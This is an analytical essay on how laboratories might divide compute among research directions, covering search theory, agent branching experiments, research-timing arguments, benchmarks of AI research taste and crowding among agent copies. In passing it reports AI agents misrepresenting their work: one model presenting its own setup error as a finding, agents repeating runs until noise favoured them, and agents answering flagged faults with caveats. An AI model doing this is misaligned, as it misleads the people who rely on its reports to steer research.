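Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) describes a searcher facing closed boxes with unknown rewards. The searcher pays to open each box and keeps only the best reward found. This model fits some research better than a slot machine does. For example, a company looking for a better training method pays for every method it tests but may use only one.

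One of Scully and Terenin's examples fits this case. Suppose the company already has a method worth 10. Method A costs 1 to test and has a 50% chance of being worth 14. Method B also costs 1 to test and has a 20% chance of being worth 18. A method that fails is worth nothing, and the company keeps the old one.

If the company could run only one test, it should choose A. Testing A has an expected gain of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1, against 0.2 × 8 − 1 = 0.6 for B. But the company can run both tests, one after the other. Weitzman's rule gives each method a *reservation price*, the value that the current method would need to have for the test to be only just worth its cost. For a method that is worth R with probability p and otherwise nothing, and costs c to test, the reservation price z solves p(R − z) = c, so:

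z = R − c/p

This gives 14 − 2 = 12 for A and 18 − 5 = 13 for B. Both are above 10, so the company should keep searching, starting with B. If B succeeds, the company has a method worth 18 and stops. If B fails, it tests A.

Testing B first is worth 0.2 × 18 + 0.8 × 11 − 1 = 11.4, where 11 is the expected value of going on to test A. Testing A first is worth 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10.6 − 1 = 11.3. Testing A first is worth less because, if A succeeds, the company has a method worth 14 and no longer has reason to test B, so it gives up the chance of 18. If the company tests B first and B fails, it can still test A.

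The gap here is less than 1%, though Scully and Terenin note that looking only one step ahead can make it arbitrarily large in other cases. When every success would be worth the same, the rule reduces to trying the direction with the highest chance of success per dollar.

### Why looking for the single best result favours risk

In Weitzman's own example, from industrial research, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product. One technology, alpha, costs 15 to develop, takes one period and would save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The other, omega, costs 20, takes two periods and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240; otherwise it saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper, faster and less risky, but the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for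 the best plan that starts with alpha.

Once a laboratory has a fallback, how badly a direction fails doesn't matter, because the laboratory won't use the result. Only results better than the fallback count. Spreading out a direction's possible rewards while keeping the same average therefore never lowers its reservation price, and raises it when more of the spread lies above that price.

The same effect appears when a laboratory runs many projects and keeps the best. Suppose the results of a safe direction follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, while those of a risky direction have an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 3. With one project, the safe direction is better, with an expected result of 10 against 9. With two, the risky direction is slightly ahead, with an expected best result of 10.7 against 10.6. With 25, its lead grows to 14.9 against 12.0.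 Cheap agents can therefore strengthen the case for risky directions by letting a laboratory run 25 projects instead of one, even if the directions themselves have not changed.

This argument holds only if one good result is enough, as in AlphaEvolve's search for a faster way to multiply matrices, where nobody needs the second-best method. A team that has to find every serious fault in a model cares about the total value of its findings, and ten ordinary ones may be worth more than one brilliant one. The argument also depends on the budget. If the company can afford only one of Weitzman's two technologies, it should choose alpha, and Weitzman showed that the rule no longer gives the right order when the searcher can open only some of the boxes.

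The directions also have to differ in true value, not only in score. Suppose 25 directions are all worth exactly 10, but their scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest-scoring direction will score about 16 but still be worth 10. A laboratory that picks the highest scorer from many directions should therefore retest it with fresh data before giving it more compute.

### Tests on research agents

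Researchers have begun to compare such rules on research agents. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) observed that an agent working for days tends to settle on one approach and refine it. On one programming task, eight runs of the same agent ended with scores from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more compute. They compared three ways to spend the same budget: one long run, the best of four shorter runs, and a scheme that branches repeatedly.

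The third scheme is close to successive halving. Four agents start separately, and the best one continues alone. After a third of the budget is used, and again after two thirds, four new agents start with copies of the leader's files but not its conversation history, and the best of them takes over. Each branch gets about 6% of the budget. Over 13 tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the branching scheme averaged 0.78, against 0.54 for the best of four runs and 0.47 for the single run. It scored highest even though, by this schedule, the nine losing branches use about 54% of the compute.

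Exploration was only part of the reason. On 11 of the tasks, branching alone raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.57, clearing the conversation history alone raised it to 0.55, and doing both raised it to 0.71. The long single run scored higher on one task, a code-breaking task. The runs cost roughly $60 to $1,000 each, and all the tasks had exact automatic scores. The agents were also trying different approaches to one problem, so the experiment does not directly show how to divide compute between different problems.

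*PrimeScientist* (Yu, Bai et al., 2026) tests whether an agent should explore less as its budget runs down. A discovery can guide only the experiments that come after it, so exploration is more useful early. The agent keeps a tree of research plans and picks each branch with a probability proportional to Q^α, where Q is the branch's average score so far and α is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget that remains, up to a maximum of 10. If two branches have averages of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent picks the better one 55% of the time with the full budget left, 67% with a quarter left and 86% with a tenth left.

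*AlphaLab* (2026), another research agent, gives its strategist a rougher version of this policy as written instructions. The strategist may explore freely with more than 20 experiments left. With 5 to 10 left, it should only refine the top performers, and with fewer than 5, it needs strong evidence that an experiment will beat the current best.

On eight tasks, Yu and colleagues' rule scored 0.598 on average. Always picking the best branch scored 0.563, an upper-confidence rule 0.551, and picking at random 0.546. These differences are modest, and the team ran each rule only once per task. In a second test with a smaller model, the changing exponent scored 0.537, a fixed exponent of 10 scored 0.507, random choice scored 0.502, and a fixed exponent of 3 scored 0.452. There is no obvious reason why a moderate preference for good branches should do worse than both a strong preference and none,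 so chance probably explains part of these results.

PrimeScientist clearly needed fewer experiments than a simpler agent that refines a single line of work. On 12 AI research tasks, it scored 10% higher with about half as many attempts, although one task accounted for much of the higher score. On a set of programming tasks repeated three times, the two agents' average scores were almost identical, but PrimeScientist needed 24% fewer attempts. Both agents had the same token budget, so PrimeScientist spent more of its tokens on planning and fewer on trials. This suits a laboratory that spends little money on running agents and a lot on running experiments. However, the researchers did not match the two agents' chip use, so the saving in experiment compute is still unknown.

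### Where the models break

All five rules assume that somebody has already listed the directions, but finding directions worth listing is a large part of research. Yu and colleagues include this work in their formal model, where proposing plans and carrying them out use the same budget. In one of their cases, the agent had to explain why separately trained neural networks learn to classify the same images in a similar order. Its first plan scored 0.689. After seeing the result, it proposed two other explanations, and follow-up experiments on one of them raised the score to 0.857. The agent had not yet proposed that explanation when it began using the budget, so no rule could have allocated compute to it at the start.

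A second difficulty is that rewards arrive late, or only through a proxy measure. Delay hurts successive halving most. If one direction scores 5 after the first unit of compute and never passes 6, while another scores 1 at first and would reach 20 after ten units, successive halving drops the second in the first round. A laboratory can reduce this problem with a longer first round, but then it can test fewer directions on the same budget.

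A bad proxy is worse than a delay because more data doesn't correct it. A laboratory might use trick questions as its proxy for honesty, and one direction might raise the score by teaching the model to recognise such questions. An upper-confidence rule or Thompson sampling will then move more and more compute to that direction. Each new trial makes the estimate of the score more precise but doesn't show that the score measures the wrong thing.

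The rules also treat directions as independent, though results in one often change the value of others. OpenAI's success with the Euler equations made the Navier–Stokes problem look far more promising within days. Weitzman thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a searcher should first open a box that would teach them a lot about the others, but could not turn this into a simple rule. Some directions are also worth more together than separately. For example, a system that monitors AI agents and a test of whether agents can evade it are each worth little without the other. The formula for known returns misses this because it adds up the directions' separate values. Similarly, when parallel agents choose nearly the same projects, 25 projects give fewer than 25 independent chances of an excellent result.

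Weitzman listed most of these limits, along with projects that a company can abandon halfway and searches that run in parallel. He suggested using the rule as "a rough planning guide of sorts", which still seems right. A laboratory can reasonably let successive halving or Thompson sampling divide compute among projects that share a score it trusts. It should use judgement to set aside compute for directions without such a score before running the rule, because all these rules will give little or no compute to a direction whose results are recorded as zero.

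### What to do now and what to leave for later

A laboratory can also save part of its budget for later. If next year's agents do more research per dollar, work that can wait will cost less. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues half-jokingly worked out when an astronomer should put off a long calculation in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). At the time, the computing power available at a given price doubled about every 18 months. If a calculation takes N months on today's machine, an astronomer who waits s months and then buys a faster one will finish in s + N/2^(s/18) months. Waiting leads to an earlier finish only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. In that case, the astronomer should wait until a new machine could do the calculation in 26 months, and then start.

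Suppose, for illustration, that research agents doubled in speed every six months. The threshold would fall to under nine months. A project that would take today's agents 24 months would finish in about 17.5 if the laboratory waited almost nine months before starting. The formula exaggerates the case for waiting because it assumes that the buyer must keep the first machine. A laboratory that rents its agents can start now and switch to better ones as they arrive. It still has a reason to save money for later, but mainly for projects that are mostly agent labour, since checking and slow experiments may not get cheaper as fast.

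The philosopher Toby Ord set out the wider considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project about work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. The main reason to delay is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a problem is, the harder it is to see what it will look like, so people who start early may choose the wrong problem or approach, or do something that others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

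Other considerations favour an early start. Changing course is worth more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Early work can also attract money and people, so that one hour now leads to many hours later. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can begin, so adding more workers at the end doesn't help. Ord was least sure about this last consideration. He advised setting directions and building capacity first and leaving most of the specific research for later, with exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real or helps a field get started.

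A reader objected in the comments that researchers learn things from concrete work that they would never learn from theorising, and that people are more likely to join a field that is already doing interesting work. Ord's exceptions partly allow for this. But the objection is still a reason not to delay all specific research, because it is hard for a laboratory to choose a good direction without having tried a few.

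Nearsightedness matters less when the problem is closer. In 2014 Ord cited a survey whose median estimate gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives a median of 2038, 12 years away, for AI that transforms the world, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. Ord concludes that people should prepare somewhat more for early arrival than the probabilities alone would suggest, but should also keep funding slow work, such as foundational research and new fields, which could be extremely valuable if transformative AI takes longer. Ord adds that the people already working on AI risk may be preparing too heavily for early arrival.

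The prospect of AI research labour is another reason to wait. In *Which questions can't we punt*, Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and a co-author argue that people who study AI strategy should concentrate on questions that need answers soon, even if others matter more in the end. They expect AI to eventually raise humanity's capacity for such research to 100 times today's level, perhaps in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Further human study of a question that can wait until then may add very little. They would postpone much of the work on controlling superintelligent AI, space governance and the welfare of AI systems, unless someone gives a reason why a particular question is urgent. They still recommend a brief first analysis of postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

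Ord replied that this works as one factor among several but not as a filter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems will later do more than 100 times as much work on a question, and a 50% chance that they will add nothing. The value of working on it now falls by about half. Some questions are more than twice as valuable as others, so a question can still be the best choice after its value is halved. At a 90% chance the value falls by a factor of ten, but Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that the AI work will arrive in time. People may need the answer early or lack access to the best systems, or AI may become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

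Ord's argument fits the formula for known returns because he also assumes logarithmic returns. A laboratory can multiply each vᵢ by the probability that later agents will not do the work. With the earlier budget of 100 and values of 3, 2 and 1, a 50% chance that later agents will cover direction 1 lowers its value to 1.5. The split then changes from (55, 33, 12) to about (33, 48, 19), so direction 1 still gets a third of the budget. At 90%, its value falls to 0.3 and the split becomes about (2, 69, 29). Ord points out that real AI help may fall somewhere between nothing and an overwhelming amount, which would change these numbers.

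A laboratory can most safely postpone work that consists mainly of agent labour, that a machine can check, and that no other project depends on, such as a large set of routine software tests. A study that follows the same users for a year should start now, because better agents cannot shorten the year. Work on deciding which directions deserve attention should also start now, because later agents will need goals to work towards. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that alignment research that seems too slow to finish in time is still worth doing, because people can hand even a very incomplete research agenda to capable AI systems when they arrive. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study.

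## How well AI systems judge which research is worth doing

Before dividing its compute, a laboratory has to list the possible research directions and estimate what each is worth. If it wants AI systems to do this, it needs to know how good their judgement is. Researchers call this judgement *research taste*, a term they use for at least three abilities: choosing a problem, designing experiments for a problem somebody else has chosen, and judging other people's proposals. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. For example, a doctoral student may run excellent experiments on a question that was not worth asking, and a good grant reviewer may rarely have original ideas.

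Most tests measure only one of these abilities, although their titles often refer to taste in general. AI systems do better at designing experiments than at the other two, but the results for those two are harder to interpret because human experts often disagree about the right answer.

### Designing experiments for a given problem

An AI model could do well on a research test just because it programs well. To prevent this, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) splits the work between two agents. The model being tested acts as the Researcher and only describes experiments in words. A second model, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs each experiment on a single chip and reports the results.

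Jaffe and Sherburn keep the benchmark's eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published one task that they chose not to use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, averaged over the languages. The Researcher has 40 hours of chip time for all its experiments and has to decide, for example, whether to start by filtering out spam or by finding out how often it can repeat the few pages in Zulu.

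Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same budget and coding agent, but without AI help in planning experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline for 20 models, which each made six attempts per task.

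The main result is a *compute multiplier*. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When two runs end on different scores, the comparison uses the lower score, counting the weaker run's whole budget but only the hours the stronger run took to reach that score.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the test, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it matched the experts with less than half the compute. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ greatly between them. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, since it sets their average run against the best human run. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including pay.

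One objection is that TasteVal measures how well a model optimises a score, which is not what most people mean by taste. Someone else has chosen the problem, and the Researcher sees a reliable score after every attempt. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison also understates the models' performance relative to the experts, who could see the score.

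In a sample of 540 of the models' final submissions, none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for anyone to invent much, so this result doesn't show a difference in originality between the models and people.

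Claude Fable 5.1 showed a clearer weakness in interpreting results. The best experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. The model rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just this variation.

The objection is therefore partly right. TasteVal measures how efficiently a researcher uses experiments once the goal is clear. This is a real research skill, especially useful where chips are scarce, but TasteVal doesn't show whether a model would have picked a goal worth pursuing.

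### Judging proposals

Anthropic has tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reported that the best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience, and assigned four of them to each question. The researchers scored the proposals alone on a scale from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

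Before discussion, the researchers barely agreed. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of others 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. The benchmark uses only these high-confidence judgements, and only pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart.

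The 77% is an estimate of how often other researchers would agree with the first on these selected pairs, which are clear cases. For many pairs, no second researcher had read both proposals, so Baig and colleagues took one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first, and checked which score was higher. On an ordinary pair of these proposals, the experts' preferences are close to random, so no model could predict them much better than chance.

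Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60%, and the other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing. The 60% could also be luck, since the best of 19 models guessing at random would typically score about 60% on 92 pairs. But luck is a less likely explanation because Fable 5 also improved with longer reasoning, from 48% to 60% in this test and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time.

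Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models also gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, or about three more correct answers, since the test had only 18 pairs.

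A model that agreed with experts as often as they agree with each other could give researchers useful first comments on their proposals. It could also sort a long list of proposals so that people could read the ones it ranked highest. But agreement with experts doesn't show that the research they preferred would have worked. A benchmark that measures agreement also can't identify a model with better judgement than the experts, because it would count each of the model's disagreements with them as an error.

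In *TASTE*, the researchers had 90 minutes to score the proposals for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, plus an hour of discussion. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. This seems fair, since researchers choosing a project for the next year would read related papers, ask colleagues and perhaps try a small experiment.

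### Choosing problems

It is hardest to test whether AI systems can choose good problems, because nobody has a list of the right ones. One solution is to compare the problems they choose with those researchers went on to study. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and asked them to write research proposals. It then compared more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers researchers in those fields published between January and August 2026.

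Another AI model judged whether each paper and the proposals closest to it had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Agreement on rarer features counted for more. Researchers' ideas also differ, so Zhong and colleagues measured how well the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that human level in the papers they cited and 18% in their ideas.

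The table gives results for machine learning systems, the largest field. It shows the share of 2026 papers that had a match on each feature, for agents that each started with an assigned topic.

| Compared with | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Proposals by Llama 4 Scout (Meta, 2025) | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
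| Proposals by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can find the directions a community works on but propose different ways of pursuing them from the community's own. For example, one paper's method reduced the overhead of moving parts of a large model in and out of memory by retraining the component that decides which parts to use. An agent that had found the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts the model would need.

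Their conclusion holds for broad directions. In one field, agents that could read each other's proposals covered nearly all the tasks and methods that human researchers used, but only about half of the combinations. However, the specific problems DeepSeek proposed also differed greatly from those in the human papers, as the table shows. Writing more proposals did not help much, even when there were as many proposals as papers. The agents' ideas also tended to resemble one another, and *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found the same.

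A proposal that matches no paper could be a bad idea, or a good one that people have missed. To find out which, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 reviewers to score 192 documents, half of them 2026 papers and half AI proposals, without knowing the source of each. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the proposals 39. The gap was largest for expected success, where the papers averaged 71 and the proposals 50. On that measure, proposals that matched no paper scored 26 points lower than the papers, while the other proposals scored 15 points lower. Zhong and colleagues take this as evidence that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

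That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Both groups of proposals scored about 11 points below the papers in overall rating. The reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-written, so the test was not very blind, and some reviewers may have marked down work they thought a machine wrote. Published papers also have an advantage on expected success, because researchers often don't write up projects that fail.

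In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Andy Hall and Andy Myers (2026) compared AI research proposals with the work of a single scholar, James Snyder, a prominent political economist who had supervised Hall's doctorate. They showed 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers, then asked each model to write 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers without knowing which was which. In this test, called SnyderBench, they judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which study would teach us more if nobody knew the answer yet.

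The graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the frontier models released from January 2026 onward beat Snyder on design. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, although such states may differ in many other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which circumstances outside the researcher's control make two groups comparable. But the graders still mostly thought Snyder's papers asked more valuable questions.

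Snyder published many of these papers decades ago, so the newer models could use methods developed since. Beating the designs is therefore less impressive than it sounds, though it still shows that the models can use those methods well. The weakness of the result about questions is that the human graders did not consistently agree on which ones were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a person asked it. It is also possible that some political science questions are better than others, but doctoral students cannot reliably judge which from a short summary.

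### Research from start to finish

Real projects require all three abilities, along with decisions about when to give up on an idea. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues) describes two case studies based on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers behind those papers wrote down their main research questions, and agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The same researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

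The agents came up with directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never made another major change of approach. Their own AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

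Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of them are known sceptics of rapid AI self-improvement, and they recruited collaborators with other views. Some of these collaborators thought the agents lacked creativity, and others thought they had become stuck on early conclusions. If the agents did become stuck, a laboratory could fix some of the problem by changing how it runs them, for example by restarting them from a fresh copy, as in the branching scheme that Microsoft tested.

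In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including research design, and the models got about the same information as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch uses for its employees.

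The models' mistakes resembled those in the case studies. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models.

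Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two ranked highest on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

Failures in such tests can come from trouble carrying out an idea as well as from poor judgement about what to study. In another Epoch experiment, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. The better model achieved about 15% of that method's improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short of its result, so some of the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea.

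Both of the original models also repeated nearly identical runs until random variation made their method look better. A laboratory that lets agents choose directions using their own reports would allocate its compute based on results like these.

### Human preference and later publication as standards

TASTE and SnyderBench reward models for proposing or preferring what people like, and IdeaTaste rewards them for proposing what people publish. Both standards favour conformity. On IdeaTaste's matching score, a dull idea that many groups pursued in 2026 would beat a brilliant one that nobody took up. Publication also depends on what researchers could fund and finish in time. A similar benchmark, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), calls the ability it tests forecasting, which is a more accurate name than taste. The earlier *TastyBench* also measured popularity,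 using growth in citations.

IdeaTaste's own results show that matching human ideas can be a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and scored 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5. These averages are rough because each model had only about 16 proposals, but a 24-point difference is hard to dismiss. A laboratory that chose between these two models on matching alone would probably pick the one with worse proposals.

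Conformity is a particular problem for a laboratory that needs only one excellent result and so has reason to favour risky directions. A reviewer who asks whether a proposal is likely to work will tend to reject these directions. So an AI judge that learned to imitate reviewers could make the laboratory's choices worse even as its benchmark score rose.

Human opinion still deserves some weight. When experienced researchers strongly agree that a proposal is bad, they often know of a practical obstacle or an earlier failure. Their agreement is more useful for rejecting bad proposals than for choosing the best of the good ones.

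Researchers can also compare judgements with what happens when someone carries out the research. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* asks models to predict, before any experiment, which idea in each of 11,488 pairs will do better on a benchmark. This avoids rewarding conformity but covers only ideas with a measurable result. Zhong and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which experts initially rated AI ideas above human ones, but the advantage shrank once people carried out the ideas.

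For research without a benchmark, a laboratory could carry out a random sample of proposals, including some that reviewers disliked, and have experts judge the results without seeing the original ratings. At TasteVal's average of $282 per run, agents could try 200 small projects for about $56,000. Judging the results would probably cost more than the runs. Experts might still disagree about which results mattered, but they would be judging finished work instead of guessing how a proposal would turn out.

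### How fast the results are moving

Across these tests, AI systems judge best when an experiment can quickly correct them, and their progress in such cases has been fast. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier of frontier models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months since (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). SnyderBench shows a similar jump in experimental design at the start of 2026.

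Other measures in the same study show slower progress. The models' final scores on TasteVal, regardless of compute, have doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The compute multiplier can grow faster than the final score because returns to compute diminish. Suppose an expert scores 95 after 20 hours and 100 after 40. A model that scores 5% more at each point reaches 100 after about 20 hours, so its compute multiplier is about 2, but its final score is only 5% higher than the expert's. The three-month figure is more relevant to a laboratory that is short of chips, while the 14.6-month figure is more relevant to how good its results will be.

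Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Predicting an experiment's result is more like choosing a project than running the experiment is, because a laboratory has to choose before it sees any results.

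There is no comparable trend for choosing problems. In IdeaTaste, the two models from 2025 matched more human ideas than the four from 2026, which mainly shows that matching is a poor measure of progress. None of the six models IdeaTaste tested was among the strongest available, and TASTE came out before Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Newer models may do better on both tests.

The lack of a trend in choosing problems matters for forecasts of AI progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend, restated in terms of general capability, into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI could speed up its own development. The estimated chance that improving taste alone would make progress accelerate continuously rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This extrapolation, which they call naive, assumes that choosing problems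 improves as fast as designing experiments. No test has yet shown this. As long as experts agree on the better proposal only about half the time, it will also be hard to tell whether an AI system has become better at choosing than they are.

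## Why many agents choose the same projects

An AI system can rank research projects well and still waste most of its effort if a thousand copies of it all start on the project they rank first. Each copy makes a sensible choice given what it knows. But the copies share weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds) and read the same papers, so they arrive at much the same ranking unless somebody tells them what the others are doing. The second copy to take the top project often adds less than it would have by taking the tenth.

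Human researchers start from more varied positions. One has a laboratory full of mice, another wrote a thesis on statistics, and a third dislikes the leading theory. These differences lead people to choose different projects even when they would rank the projects the same way. Copies of a model lack most of these differences. Their answers can still vary because a model picks each word at random from the likely ones, but training often makes one answer much more likely than the rest.

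*The Same Dice*, a small experiment from November 2026, put the same seven choices to 320 fresh instances of one Claude model. It was run by Artificial Wasteland, a website built by instances of Claude. The 40 instances that received no special instructions all picked 37 as a number from 1 to 100, and all picked the same one of the site's twelve programmes of work. One explained that it could finish and check that work in a single night, which is a good reason for one instance to choose it but not for all 40 to do so. People have favourites too, but weaker ones. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, all 40 instances said seven, compared with a third of British adults in a YouGov poll.

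Telling the instances to avoid one another helped only partly. When asked for a number that few of the others would give, many looked for something random in their surroundings and found a code that labelled the session. Every instance had the same code, and 18 of the 40 gave the number 60. Instances with a private random token gave 32 different numbers, about as many as 40 random picks from 1 to 100 would produce. Picking a number is not research, and the site is an unusual source, but the test suggests that copies trying to differ also need some information that the others lack.

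### Measuring the overlap

Let pᵢ be the probability that an agent chooses project i. Two agents both choose project i with probability pᵢ², so the chance that they choose the same project, whichever it is, is the sum of these squares. The *effective number of projects* is the inverse of that chance:

effective number = 1/Σpᵢ²

The effective number is the number of equally popular projects that would produce the observed amount of overlap. The instances that tried to avoid one another picked 14 different numbers, but nearly half of the instances picked 60, so the effective number was only about 4.

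A laboratory may care more about how many different projects its agents will cover. The chance that none of N agents chooses project i is (1 − pᵢ)^N, so if they choose independently:

expected number of distinct projects = Σ[1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

The research group Averroes Labs let 120 agents built on leading models each choose a project in AI safety. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that their choices overlapped as much as if each agent had picked at random from about 60 equally likely projects. When the agents used a weighted random draw, the figure rose to about 890. The second formula converts these figures into the number of projects covered. The row for 1,200 agents is an extrapolation.

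| Agents | Even split over 60 projects | Even split over 890 projects |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 52 | 112 |
| 1,200 | 60 | 659 |

With 120 agents, a fifteenfold rise in the effective number of projects only about doubles the number covered, since 120 agents can't cover more than 120 projects. With 1,200 agents, the same rise would multiply the number covered by eleven. Crowding therefore reduces coverage more as agents get cheaper and laboratories run more of them.

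The figure of 52 is a minimum, because an even split gives the lowest possible coverage for a given effective number. If 13% of agents instead choose one very popular project and all the others choose different ones, the effective number is again about 60, but 120 agents cover about 105 projects. A laboratory should therefore look at the whole distribution before deciding how bad its crowding is. Both figures also depend on how the laboratory divides research into projects. If it counts "testing whether models lie" as one project, it will find more overlap than if it counts each kind of lie separately.

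Crowding weakens the case for running many risky projects and keeping the best. In the earlier example of a risky direction, 25 independent projects had an expected best result of 14.9. If the 25 agents choose only five different projects, and repeating a project gives the same result, the expected best result falls to about 12.5.

### AI ideas compared with human papers

The largest comparison with human research is Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026). They sorted papers from 12 fields into 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power or the treatment of pancreatic cancer, based on which papers cite the same earlier work. In each run, they gave an AI system five related papers from one area and asked for a new research idea. Five models, each working in five agent frameworks, produced 219,655 usable ideas.

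All five frameworks prompted the model for novel ideas. The simplest did this in one step. The other four let the model search for more papers, and used self-criticism, planning in stages, discussion among several agents or tournaments between hypotheses.

Tang and Yang compared the ideas using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The distance between two lists is zero when they point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. *Breadth* is the average distance between pairs of ideas in one research area. The second measure is an idea's distance from the average of its five starting papers. For the third, they took the most frequent tenth of keywords in each field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared in the AI ideas. The fourth is an estimate of each idea's impact, based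 on the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it.

| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
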